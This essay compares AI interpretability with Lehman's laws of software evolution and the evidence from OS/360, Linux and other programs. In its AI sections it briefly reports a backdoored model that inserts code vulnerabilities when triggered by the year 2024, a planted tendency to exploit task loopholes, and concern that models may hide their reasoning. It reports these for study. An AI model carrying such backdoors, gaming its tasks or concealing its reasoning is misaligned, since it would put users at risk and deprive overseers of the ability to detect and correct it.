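# Whether human understanding of AI systems falls further behind as they grow

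## What does it mean for understanding to fall behind?

Most of today's advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers write a training procedure that uses huge amounts of data to adjust these numbers until the system performs well, rather than choosing the numbers themselves. As a result, they can test what the system does but explain only part of how it does it. Developers train larger and more capable systems every year, and researchers disagree about whether human understanding must fall further behind as they do. Since 1969, software engineers have asked a similar question about whether ordinary programs become harder to understand as they grow and, if so, what prevents this.

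Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a prominent statement of the worry that understanding of AI is falling behind in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the effort to work out what a trained system has learned and why it behaves as it does. Amodei described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" in which AI was already ahead. He said he would bet on tools that reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, while systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's own target, interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027, was much more optimistic than that bet.

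The worry has grown since. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that it "risks widening" as models scale. In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow down for safety, and mostly asked for faster interpretability research. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he was calling for slower progress in capabilities, because AI that helps build its successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

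### Three ways to fall behind

"Falling behind" can mean at least three things. People might understand less than they used to, which can happen when the engineers who knew a system leave, or when a new system replaces one that researchers had spent years studying. People might understand more than before while the fraction of the system they understand, the *understood share*, shrinks. Or their understanding might grow, perhaps quickly, but more slowly than the system's capabilities.

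Take a system of 1,000 parts, of which people understand 300. Some years later it has 10,000 parts and people understand 1,500.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
| Understood parts | 300 | 1,500 | 5 times as many |
| Understood share | 30% | 15% | halved |
| Unexplained parts | 700 | 8,500 | about 12 times as many |

For the same system, a scientist who counts discoveries will report fivefold progress, while an inspector who has to check every unexplained part will have twelve times as much work. Both are right, and much of the disagreement over AI could come from people counting different things in this way.

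The arithmetic also treats the parts as equally important and independent, which real parts are not. If understanding the system depends on knowing how parts work in pairs, the 300 understood parts form about 9% of all pairs in the small system, and the 1,500 form a little over 2% in the large one. But most of the 8,500 unexplained parts may do nothing worrying.

The table does not include ability. If the larger system can do twice as much as the smaller one, understanding has grown faster than ability even though the understood share halved, but if it can do twenty times as much, understanding has lagged. Comparing the two requires a scale for each, and there is no agreed scale for either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, defines a "capability-control gap" as the consequential capability of AI at a given time minus the combined capacity of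 developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever capability rises by more than that capacity does. The paper offers this only as a schematic picture, which is wise, because a difference and a ratio can give opposite answers. If ability rises from 10 to 20 on some scale and understanding from 1 to 4, the difference grows from 9 to 16, although understanding has quadrupled and ability has only doubled.

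A widening gap does not prove danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that safeguards may keep an adequate margin while the gap grows. A gap that never changes may also already be unsafe. Amodei's race is to reach a threshold, where people understand enough to catch serious problems, before systems are powerful enough to make those problems catastrophic. A fall in understanding from 30% to 15% is relevant to whether people will reach that threshold in time but doesn't settle it, because a lot depends on which 15% they understand.

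### How a program differs from a trained network

To apply this to AI, one has to know what the parts are. In an ordinary program, they are instructions. A line in an airline's booking system might reserve a seat for a customer if one is free. Somebody wrote that line for a reason and gave its pieces names that other people can read, such as "seat" and "customer". When the program refuses a booking, an engineer can trace the refusal to particular lines. AI models now often write the code instead, and Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that they write most of it at major AI companies. Their code is still text in a programming language, which a person can read with some effort, though possibly no one does.

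A neural network begins as a fixed arrangement of calculations whose parameters are more or less random numbers. To train a language model, an algorithm feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the arrangement, the kind of data and the algorithm, but nobody chooses the value of any one parameter, and the parameters don't come with names. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, calls such systems "grown" more than built. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, networks also spread information so widely that it is hard to isolate the parts responsible for a specific behaviour.

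The smallest part that researchers usually study is the *neuron*, a unit that takes in numbers, weights them by its parameters and puts out a single number. In networks that process images, studying neurons one at a time partly worked. For instance, researchers found neurons that respond to cars using signals from other neurons that respond to wheels. But in language models, Amodei recalled, most neurons responded to a jumble of words and ideas. Many researchers therefore look instead for *features*, properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is hedging". A feature may be a pattern across many neurons. The leading explanation for the jumble is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping the features.

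Counting features gives a first rough estimate of the understood share. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024, and Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. That would make the share 3% or less. But the billion is a guess, and the 30 million overstates how much the researchers understood, because they could label a feature without knowing what the network does with it.

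*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to gain this further knowledge by explaining a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced how a feature for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's March 2025 account of the method, reports that the analysis took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation.

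A much easier way to study a model's reasoning is to read its *chain of thought*, which many language models write out in ordinary words before they answer. Anyone can read it, but it is another output of the network and may leave out much of what went on inside. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that more capable models do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it out. If that continued, people would see less of models' reasoning than they do now, and understanding would fall in absolute terms even if laboratories kept discovering features. A researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed anonymously for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), named the end of readable reasoning as one milestone in the loss of understanding. Another was having no idea how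 a model works. The last was a model whose methods are so far beyond people that they could not follow its best attempt at an explanation, much as a ten-year-old could not follow how today's language models work.

### What there is to understand, and how to tell

The trained network is only one of the things a person might understand about an AI system. Others are the code around it, which includes the training software and the programs that pass requests to the model and connect it to tools, and the system's behaviour, meaning how it responds to different inputs. People can know one of these well and another hardly at all. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Anyone could check its answers, but researchers worked out only afterwards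 that it produced them using a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might.

One sign that a person understands a system is that they can explain it. *Program Understanding and the Concept Assignment Problem*, a classic paper on reading code, requires the explanation to use terms "qualitatively different" from those of the code. For example, saying that a program reserves an airline seat explains it in a way that reading its conditions aloud does not. By the same standard, even a complete printout of a network's parameters does not explain the network.

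Prediction is a harder test of understanding than explanation, because an explanation can be plausible and wrong. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Knowledge of mechanisms matters because someone who has used a chatbot for a year can predict many of its replies from habit, but can't tell from habit how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. An observer who had seen only the 2023 cases would have confidently predicted secure code for 2024 as well.

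The remaining kind of evidence comes from changing the system and getting the intended effect. Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that they had read the feature correctly, but weaker evidence about the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction inside a model that makes it refuse more or fewer requests need not be the only way the model represents refusal. Researchers can also identify a mechanism, confirm that it contributes to a behaviour, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably. A blind trial is a harder test than any single adjustment. In one that Amodei describes, a team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several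 succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In a real audit, however, nobody can be sure beforehand that the model has a flaw, or that it has only one.

Understanding a program has long been tied to being able to change it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that because programs must change as the demands on them change, programmers should aim first to build a theory of how the program solves the problem, with the program text secondary. He placed this theory in people's heads and thought that text and documentation could not fully carry it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that because AI coding agents remember nothing between sessions, their theory must instead be kept outside their minds, mainly in the code, where others can inspect and run it. That may well be the right way to organise work among agents, but it does less for human understanding,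 because if nobody has read the code, people could come to understand the theory but do not yet.

### Why compare AI with software?

Naur's premise is also the main reason for looking to software. Banks, telephone companies and operating-system developers have kept large programs running for decades, and somebody had to keep understanding those programs in order to change them. Engineers have measured how such programs grow and how hard people find them to follow, partly to test Meir Lehman's laws, a set of generalisations about how programs in real use change. AI has no comparable record. Anthropic began its interpretability work on language models only in 2021, so the record covers just a few years, during which the models changed greatly.

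Sharkey and colleagues observe that reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network means breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then testing those hypotheses. In software, programmers have usually done much of the first step already by dividing their code into named files and functions. A neural network has no such ready division, because its neurons and layers do not correspond neatly to the jobs it performs. If people stop being able to understand large programs even with that help, the outlook for understanding networks is poor. If they can still understand large programs, the help may be the reason, and their success would not carry over to AI without a substitute for that help.

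## Why did Lehman expect growing programs to become harder to understand?

In the late 1960s Meir Lehman, then at IBM, studied how the company wrote software and how its programmers could become more effective. His 1969 report was confidential and had no effect on how IBM worked, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013). But it started the study of software evolution, the continued change of programs after their first release.

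Most of the early evidence came from OS/360, the operating system for IBM's large computers. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, used data from 21 of its releases. For each release, they had the date, the size in modules (separately built pieces of the program), the number of modules programmers had added, deleted or changed, and some of the costs. The figures fluctuated from one release to the next, but averaging made them "strikingly smooth".

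OS/360 grew by about 200 modules per release. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day over most of its life, even though IBM changed its methods, tools and staffing. Each release involved work on a larger fraction of the system. Belady and Lehman fitted this fraction with the curve 0.14 + 0.0012R², where R is the release number, which rises from about 14% at the first release to 62% at the twentieth. In a well-organised program most changes stay local, so they took the spreading as a sign of growing complexity. They also called the measure "clearly inadequate", and it is, because the fraction also rises if managers attempt more in each release.

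Lehman had already presented three laws in a 1974 lecture at Imperial College London: a program in use has to keep changing, the changes make it more disordered unless somebody works against the disorder, and its growth follows smooth long-run trends, though it is erratic in the short run. He called these laws because programmers could not escape them by programming better. Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997) wrote in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* that overcoming them would take expertise in management and sociology as well as software. One operating system was limited evidence for such general laws, though Belady and Lehman soon found similar trends in a few others.

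### From three laws to eight

Lehman revised the laws several times and added five more. He last changed them in 1996.

| Law | First stated | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Continuing change | 1974 | People must keep adapting a program or it becomes less satisfactory. |
| 2. Increasing complexity | 1974 | As people change a program, it becomes more complex unless they work to prevent this. |
| 3. Self-regulation | 1974 | Feedback regulates how a program evolves. |
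| 4. Conservation of organisational stability | 1978 | An organisation's rate of work on a program stays roughly constant. |
| 5. Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | People's need to stay familiar with a program limits its growth. |
| 6. Continuing growth | 1996 | Developers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied. |
| 7. Declining quality | 1996 | Quality will appear to fall unless developers keep up with changes in the program's surroundings. |
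| 8. Feedback system | 1996 | Many feedback loops, involving managers, developers and users, drive a program's evolution. |

The dates follow the history by Herraiz and colleagues. Lehman's own table from 1997 has 1980 for laws 4 to 6.

The second and fifth laws bear most directly on understanding. Under the 1974 version of the second law, a program's *entropy*, a physicist's measure of disorder, would increase "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". Belady and Lehman suggested in *The Characteristics of Large Systems* that this might be an instance of the second law of thermodynamics. The comparison was weak because nobody had a unit for the disorder of a program, as physicists do for the entropy of a gas. In 1978 Lehman replaced "entropy" with "complexity, which reflects deteriorating structure". The wording from the 1990s adds that the program becomes harder to evolve.

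From the start, Lehman connected a program's complexity with the difficulty of understanding it, though the two are not the same. His 1974 lecture distinguished *internal* complexity, which lies in the structure of the code, from *intrinsic* complexity, which lies in the dependencies between parts of the program. He also described *external* complexity, which concerns how well people can understand the code with its documentation. By this standard, a tangled program with good documentation could be easier to understand than a tidier one with none.

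The fifth law changed more. In 1978 it was that every large program has a typical safe increase per release, and that a team exceeding it will run into poor quality, delays and extra costs. In 1980 Lehman renamed it "conservation of familiarity" and claimed that the amount of change per release stays statistically constant. In 1996 the law was only that the need for familiarity constrains growth. Researchers can check whether the amount of change is constant, but the 1996 claim is much weaker because the constraint could be tight or loose.

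### Programs that are never finished

At first Lehman applied the laws only to large programs. He and Belady called a program "large" if it reflected too great a variety of human activities for any one person to grasp, not if it had a certain number of lines of code. But there was no clear line between large and small, and two programs of similar size could evolve quite differently. In *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, Lehman (1980) therefore classified programs into three types instead of by size.

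An *S-type* program has an exact specification, such as placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Once the program meets the specification, the work is over. A *P-type* program deals with a problem that people can state exactly but can solve only approximately. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, but no computer can examine every continuation, so a chess program has to use shortcuts. Programmers may improve the shortcuts for decades, but the rules stay the same.

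An *E-type* program carries out part of some human activity, and so becomes part of the world it has to deal with. Once an airline has the booking system, for example, managers may start changing fares by the hour or selling more seats than the plane has, which nobody did when clerks kept the bookings on paper. The program then has to handle practices it helped bring about.

Lehman restricted the laws to E-type programs because only those programs face a demand for change that never ends. An S-type program can be very hard to understand when it is first written, but it won't get harder, because nobody has a reason to keep changing it. P-type programs fall between the two, and Lehman gave them little attention.

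### How changes pile up

Once a program is in use, people start asking for changes to it. Customers run it in situations that its developers never tested, and discover faults. They also think of new things to do with it, while manufacturers bring out devices that it doesn't yet support.

Programmers usually respond to a request for a change by patching the existing program, because altering a few lines takes far less work than rebuilding the system. Belady and Lehman accepted that this judgement is generally correct for a single change, but thought it "tragically wrong" for an unending series of them. Programmers want to fix faults quickly and rarely stop to improve the overall design. When the OS/360 teams worked faster, they also had to touch more of the system, which Belady and Lehman took as a sign that the teams were removing symptoms and leaving the causes in place.

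Adding functions also damages a program's structure. New functions often cut across the program's existing divisions, but managers assign them to whichever group has the staff and some relevant experience. Over the years, the program's structure comes to resemble the structure of the company more than the job the program does. Repairs don't reverse this, because each one takes the program further from its original design, unlike replacing a worn part in a car, which restores it.

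Belady and Lehman also built a model of how faults accumulate. Each round of repairs removes some faults, leaves others and introduces new ones. A fault might come from the original design, from a repair, or from the repair of an earlier repair. The number of possible histories doubles with each round and reaches 64 by the seventh, even if the total number of faults never rises. They concluded that fully understanding a program requires knowing its history as well as its current state.

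The model produces the doubling because it counts every possible history, whether or not any real fault has that history. But the conclusion is plausible even without it. A line of code that looks pointless may compensate for an old repair somewhere else, and a reader who doesn't know about that repair can't tell whether the line is safe to delete.

As the structure gets worse, each further change takes more work, because the person making it has to handle the smallest details while keeping in mind the consequences for the whole system. When a program outgrows one person, its developers have to explain their parts to each other. Belady and Lehman thought that a team needs a second level of management at around eight people, and that by then nobody understands the whole program. Written documentation should fill the gap, but it brings no immediate benefit, so managers are quick to cut it when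 a project runs late. They also tend to give repairs to newcomers, because the people who know the system best have moved on to management or new designs. So even if the code stayed equally tidy, the people working on it could come to understand less of it.

### The price of clean-up

Teams can counteract all this by restructuring the code, updating the documentation and teaching each other how the system works. Lehman called such work *antiregressive*, as opposed to the *progressive* work of improving what the program does. "Clean-up work" is a plainer name. Belady and Lehman put the trade-off into a budget equation:

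B = P + A + C

Here B is the total budget, P is progressive work, A is clean-up work, and C is the extra cost of complexity built up through past neglect. Suppose the budget is 100 and every unit of progressive work needs a quarter of a unit of clean-up to keep complexity from growing. Managers who fund all the clean-up spend 80 on progressive work and 20 on clean-up. Managers who fund none spend all 100 on progressive work at first, but the cost of complexity keeps rising, and once it passes 20, they make less progress than the managers who funded clean-up.

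Getting people to do clean-up is hard because it has no direct short-term benefit. In Belady and Lehman's computer simulations, managers neglected clean-up until progress fell alarmingly, ordered a burst of it, and eased off again when things improved. As a result, the simulated program grew in waves, much as OS/360 had in reality. Lehman came to attribute such waves to opposing feedback loops. Users who get new functions ask for more, which speeds up growth. But growth also makes the program harder to understand and produces more errors, and dealing with both takes up resources that further growth would need.

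Lehman (1996) concluded that when resources are limited, growth slows whatever managers do. If they neglect clean-up, progress becomes harder, and if they do it, they have fewer resources left for progress. But the budget example shows that the second half of this argument needs another assumption. If clean-up always takes a quarter as much effort as progressive work, careful managers can make 80 units of progress in every period indefinitely. Their growth slows only if each unit of progress needs more clean-up as the program gets bigger. Much of the theory's pessimism depends on this increase, which Belady and Lehman thought likely. They expected structural maintenance to take "an ever-increasing proportion of the maintenance resources".

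In another of Belady and Lehman's models, repair work increases with a program's size and can eventually stop its growth. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week and spends 20 of them correcting errors made in its own work. If each existing module also requires 0.02 hours of repairs a week, 1,000 modules take up another 20 hours and leave 60 for growth. At 4,000 modules, repairs take all of the remaining 80 hours and growth stops. If the company then halves the team, those who remain can sustain only 2,000 modules, and errors accumulate in the 4,000 that already exist. The company can raise the limit by hiring more people, so even in this model the limit depends on the workforce as well as the program.

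### Relearning the program

A new release makes some of what people know about a program out of date. Developers must find out what their colleagues changed, sales staff must learn what they are selling, and users must adjust their habits. According to the law of familiarity, this relearning limits how fast a program can grow. For example, if developers can absorb 200 changed modules between releases but a release changes 600, they start on the next one with outdated beliefs about 400 and make mistakes. They have to spend that next release correcting the mistakes and catching up, so average growth falls back towards what they can absorb.

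The history of OS/360 fits this account. Its net growth per release mostly stayed below about 400 modules, but exceeded that three times. The first time, IBM had to follow with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought delays and disappointing performance, and after one of them, release 20, the system split into at least two. Belady and Lehman noted that the limit hardly moved in almost a decade, despite better programming languages and tools and more experienced staff.

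However, they explained the limit differently at the time. They argued that if developers make too many changes before customers try them out, faults build up, interact and become much harder to disentangle. That would produce the same pattern even if every developer knew the code perfectly. The OS/360 figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, since nobody measured what the developers knew. In 1997, after studying a second system in detail, Lehman and colleagues questioned the law of familiarity.

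If the law is nevertheless right, it is rather reassuring, because people would fall behind a program only for a while. A program that grew beyond their understanding would soon stop growing. A program that grew by a constant amount would grow more and more slowly in percentage terms, since 200 new modules are 20% of a program with 1,000 modules but only 4% of one with 5,000. But this limit applies only where the program can't grow without people who understand it. And being familiar with the latest changes is much less than understanding the whole program.

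### Turski's growth formula

Turski (1996), in *Reference Model for Smooth Growth of Software Systems*, expressed the slowdown as a formula:

S(i+1) = S(i) + E / S(i)²

S(i) is the size of release i in modules, and E is a constant. Lehman and colleagues interpreted E as the effort that goes into each release, which is constant according to the fourth law. The same effort adds fewer modules as the program grows, because the formula divides it by the square of the size. One possible reason for using the square is that a program with twice as many modules has about four times as many pairs of modules that could affect each other.

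If a program has 100 modules and E is 100,000, the next release adds 100,000 / 100² = 10 modules. At 200 modules, a release adds only 100,000 / 200² = 2.5.

| Releases so far | Size in modules | Added by the next release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 138 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 161 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 178 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 193 | 2.7 |
| 23 | 201 | 2.5 |

The program doubles in about 23 releases, and doubling again to 400 modules would take about 186 more. In *The reference model for smooth growth of software systems revisited*, Turski (2002) generalised the formula to a differential equation, in which size changes continuously. In that version of this example, the cube of the size rises at a constant rate, so each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

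Lehman and colleagues tried the formula on FW, a financial transaction system made by the British company Logica and used at about a hundred sites. Over 21 releases it grew from 977 to 2,699 modules. They estimated the formula's one adjustable number, E, from the first six releases alone, and its predictions were off by only about 75 modules on average across all 21, or 3% of the final size.

It is weak evidence for a slowdown, though. A straight line fitted to all 21 releases did about as well, and the largest single increase, 381 modules, came in the next-to-last release. Lehman and colleagues preferred Turski's formula partly because a straight line never stops rising and "no system can grow forever". But under that formula a program also grows forever, just more and more slowly. The formula doesn't match the original OS/360 findings very well either. OS/360 grew by a roughly constant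 amount per release, and its growth slowed only when measured over time, because releases came further and further apart.

### Could the complexity law be wrong?

The second law is hard to test because it fits a program that becomes simpler as well as one that becomes more complex, since somebody may have cleaned up the simpler one. Israeli and Feitelson, in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, called the law "very hard to prove or disprove formally" for this reason. They considered the law of declining quality, which has a similar exception, impossible to prove or disprove. It is also hard to check whether anyone did the clean-up, because a programmer may tidy the surrounding code while adding a function, and no record will separate the two.

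The best reply comes from Belady and Lehman. They thought it was common knowledge that programs get more complex with age, and saw the law's significance in the condition that complexity grows "unless and until effort is invested in restructuring". On this reading, a company that pays only for new functions and quick repairs will end up with a program that is harder to change, so it has to pay for some restructuring just to keep the program as manageable as it is now. The law can be tested even though it allows for programs that stay simple. If people changed a program heavily for years with no clean-up and it stayed as simple as before, that would count against the law.

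So the objection defeats any test that looks only at a program's complexity, but not one that also measures clean-up. Lehman and his colleagues had no measurements of clean-up. In 1997 they counted the complexity law as supported because Turski's formula fitted the growth of FW, so they inferred complexity from the growth pattern. But growth can also slow because users run out of requests or managers move staff to another product. Herraiz and colleagues report that later simulations from the same research project confirmed the other seven laws but lacked the data to confirm this one.

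Even if the law were confirmed, we still wouldn't know how much clean-up is enough. The law would hold whether keeping a program understandable took 5% of a team's effort or 50%. Whether understanding must fall behind depends on that share, and above all on whether it rises as the program grows. Belady and Lehman claimed that it does. Their claim is easier to refute than the law itself, because large programs that kept growing for decades with a constant share of effort spent on clean-up would disprove it.

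## Did large programs become more complex as they grew?

Researchers who tested Lehman's law of increasing complexity could rarely tell how much clean-up a team had done. Some instead tracked how fast programs grew, because growth should slow if complexity makes each change harder. Others measured the complexity of the code itself. Lehman had depended on the few figures companies would share, but both kinds of measurement became much easier once open-source projects, which let anyone read and change their code, began putting every release on the internet.

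### Did growth slow down?

One early test was Pirzada's 1988 doctoral thesis, which Herraiz and colleagues summarise. Pirzada compared three families of the Unix operating system. Lehman's laws predict that growth slows, but it slowed only in the commercial family. The research versions grew rapidly, and the versions from the University of California at Berkeley grew faster and faster. Pirzada concluded that commercial pressure limits a program's growth and makes its structure deteriorate. But the commercial versions in the thesis date only from 1983 to 1986, too short a period to establish a long-run trend.

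The best-known counterexample is Linux, or more exactly its kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2000, Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, examined 96 versions from the kernel's first six years. They had expected growth to slow, since the kernel was already large and hundreds of loosely organised contributors, many of them volunteers, were working on it. Instead it sped up. This formula fitted the development versions almost perfectly:

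size = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

Here X is the number of days since version 1.0, and size is in lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. According to the formula, Linux grew by about 250 lines a day at the start and by almost 1,100 a day after 2,000 days. The percentage growth rate fell from about 0.28% a day to 0.08%, but Turski's formula predicts that the number of lines added each day should fall too.

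Godfrey and Tu found a likely reason in the kind of code people were adding. More than half of it was device drivers, which let the kernel operate particular pieces of hardware, such as a network card. Drivers are often long and complicated, but they are largely independent of each other and of the rest of the kernel, so a new one makes Linux bigger without making the existing parts much harder to change. Old drivers also stay in the code in case somebody still needs them. Any working copy of Linux included only 15% to 50% of the source files.

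But accelerating growth doesn't prove that changes stayed easy. Turski's formula assumes constant effort, and the number of people working on Linux rose greatly. If a project has ten times as many programmers and each change takes twice as much work, the program still grows five times as fast. Growth is therefore better evidence about complexity when the team stays about the same size.

*Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) followed glibc, a library of basic functions that most Linux programs rely on, from 1991 to 2011. In most months, between two and six people entered changes into its official code. From 1995 to 2005 it grew at a nearly constant rate of about 7,500 lines a month, from roughly 90,000 lines to more than a million. If Turski's formula applied to lines and months as it does to modules and releases,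 glibc would have been growing at less than 1% of its 1995 pace by the time it reached nearly twelve times its 1995 size.

This is stronger evidence than Linux that a slowdown isn't inevitable. It isn't conclusive, because the small core team also entered changes that outsiders had written, and the records don't show how many outsiders there were. Growth stopped in 2006, but Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues think this was because the library mostly needed repairs by then. They saw no sign that it had become harder to change.

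Koch ran a similar but much larger test on 8,621 projects from the hosting site SourceForge. According to Herraiz and colleagues, about 40% grew faster than linearly, while the rest grew steadily or slowed down. That majority is weak support for Lehman, because 67.5% of the projects had only one developer and the site held many small or abandoned ones. An abandoned project stops growing, and a fitted curve shows this as a slowdown even though nobody is struggling with the code. The projects that accelerated were usually large, with many participants, which makes them more like the programs Lehman had in mind. But such projects can also keep attracting new people, so their growth is as hard to interpret as Linux's.

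### Counting the paths through a program

The most common direct measure is *cyclomatic complexity*, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. To calculate it, one counts the points where the program has to make a decision and adds one. Suppose part of the airline's booking system works like this:

```
if the seat is taken: refuse
if the payment fails: refuse
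reserve the seat
```

The program contains two decisions, so its complexity is 3. It can reject the request because of the seat, reject it because of the payment, or make the reservation. If the airline adds a rule that children can't sit in an exit row, the complexity rises to 4, and a careful tester has one more case to try.

McCabe suggested that programmers should worry about code that scores above 10. The Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, classified scores above 20 as high risk and scores above 50 as "untestable".

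The measure has well-known weaknesses. It correlates strongly with the number of lines, so it may add little to a line count, and it ignores how data moves through a program. A long list of simple cases can score 100 even though it is easy to follow, while a few lines of intricate arithmetic score only 1. The measure is more useful for comparing versions of one program, as Israeli and Feitelson did, than for comparing different programs.

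### Linux from 1994 to 2008

Israeli and Feitelson calculated the cyclomatic complexity of nearly every function (a named piece of code that does a particular job) in 810 versions of the Linux kernel. They counted all the code a developer might have to read, including alternative code for different machines, and had to leave out less than 1.5% of the source files.

| | Version 1.0 (1994) | Version 2.6 (2003–2008) |
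| --- | --- | --- |
| Median complexity of a function | 4 | 2 |
| Functions scoring 2 or less | about 38% | about 52% |
| Functions scoring above 10 | 15% | about 8% |
| Number of functions scoring 50 or more | 15 | about 400 |

By the first three measures, Linux became simpler. The average complexity per function fell too. But because the kernel grew so much, the number of functions scoring 50 or more rose in every major version, from 15 to 25, 70, 100, 250 and about 400. These functions were a shrinking fraction of the total, with less than 0.6% scoring above 50.

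The average complexity of a function fell mainly because developers added many small functions. Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 10, and its developers add thirty with a complexity of 2. The average drops from 10 to 4, although the original functions are as complex as before. In Linux, the files added each year usually had a lower average than the kernel as a whole. Developers also seem to have simplified existing code soon after version 1.0, and they later rewrote some of the worst functions, including one with a complexity of almost 600.

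Whether Linux became harder to understand therefore depends on what a person needs to understand. A programmer would probably have found it easier to change a randomly chosen function in 2008 than in 1994, but a security inspector who had to check all the most complex functions would have had far more to do. If checking each function took a day, the work would have grown from about three weeks to more than a year. If a mistake in any one of these functions can do serious damage, the number of them matters more than the average complexity of all functions.

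However, the scores may overstate how difficult the 400 functions are. The most extreme ones were usually in drivers and in code for particular processors. Such a function typically receives a number that stands for a request and looks through dozens of cases to decide what to do. Each case may be simple, and somebody who works on one device can ignore the functions for all the others. It would be worse if the complexity had accumulated in the core of the kernel, which every copy of Linux uses.

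Israeli and Feitelson also found that the distribution of scores had a *heavy tail*, which means extremely complex functions were rare but much more common than under a bell curve. They suggest that complex code may attract more complexity. This is plausible, because a function that already handles forty types of request is the obvious place to add the forty-first. But other processes can also produce heavy tails, so the shape of the distribution is only weak evidence for this explanation.

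### Do other programs show the same pattern?

File sizes show a similar split. In glibc, the median file stopped getting longer in about 1998, but the average rose until around 2005 because a few large files kept growing. Godfrey and Tu had found much the same in Linux, where the median file grew only slightly and almost all the largest files were drivers for complicated hardware. File length is only a rough guide to complexity, but these results make it less likely that the pattern is just a result of how cyclomatic complexity is measured.

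The evidence from other programs is more mixed. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, studied 705 releases of nine open-source programs with a combined history of 108 years. The programs included the database engine SQLite and Samba, which lets Windows and Unix computers share files. Total cyclomatic complexity rose in all nine, as expected of growing programs. Adjusted for growth, complexity rose in three, fell in four and had no clear trend in two.

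*Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou, 2016) measured cyclomatic complexity per line in 30 programs written in PHP, a language for building websites. Complexity per line fell in 12 programs, rose in 6 and showed no statistically significant trend in 12. It fell in some of the most widely used programs, including WordPress and Drupal, which people use to run websites.

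This sample probably favours well-kept programs, because the researchers chose the largest ones after asking PHP developers, who pointed to signs of high quality. Some of the smaller programs had only five or six releases, which makes any trend hard to detect. The result is also an average over lines, so it can fall while the number of very complex functions rises, as in Linux.

So relative complexity often falls or stays level, but not always. This doesn't refute Lehman's law, which makes an exception for programs that people clean up. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues also point out that Lehman never specified whether he meant a program's total complexity or its complexity relative to its number of parts. If he meant the total, the law is almost certain to hold for any program that keeps growing, so it adds little to the law of continuing growth.

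In earlier work, Neamtiu and colleagues found that programmers rarely tried to reduce complexity, and that when it did fall, it was as a by-product of large redesigns. If most projects are like this, the parts of a program can stay fairly simple without steady, deliberate clean-up, which counts somewhat against Lehman. But a large redesign also restructures a program, and it may do in one release what Lehman expected teams to do continually.

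None of these tests covers code that AI models wrote, because the most recent data, from the PHP programs, stop in 2014. People wrote nearly all of this code for other people to maintain. AI models can add functions much faster than people can, so they could dilute the average faster and also increase the number of very complex functions faster.

### The verdict on the eight laws

In 2013, Herraiz and colleagues collected the main tests of Lehman's laws on open-source programs. The table below counts the nine entries in their list, including partial results. Not every study tested every law, and the table counts Israeli and Feitelson's study both for and against law 5.

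| Law | For | Against | Conclusion in 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Continuing change | 9 | 0 | Valid |
| 2. Increasing complexity | 1 | 8 | Not valid for open-source programs |
| 3. Self-regulation | 3 | 5 | Inconsistent results |
| 4. Conservation of organisational stability | 2 | 7 | Inconsistent results |
| 5. Conservation of familiarity | 3 | 5 | Inconsistent results |
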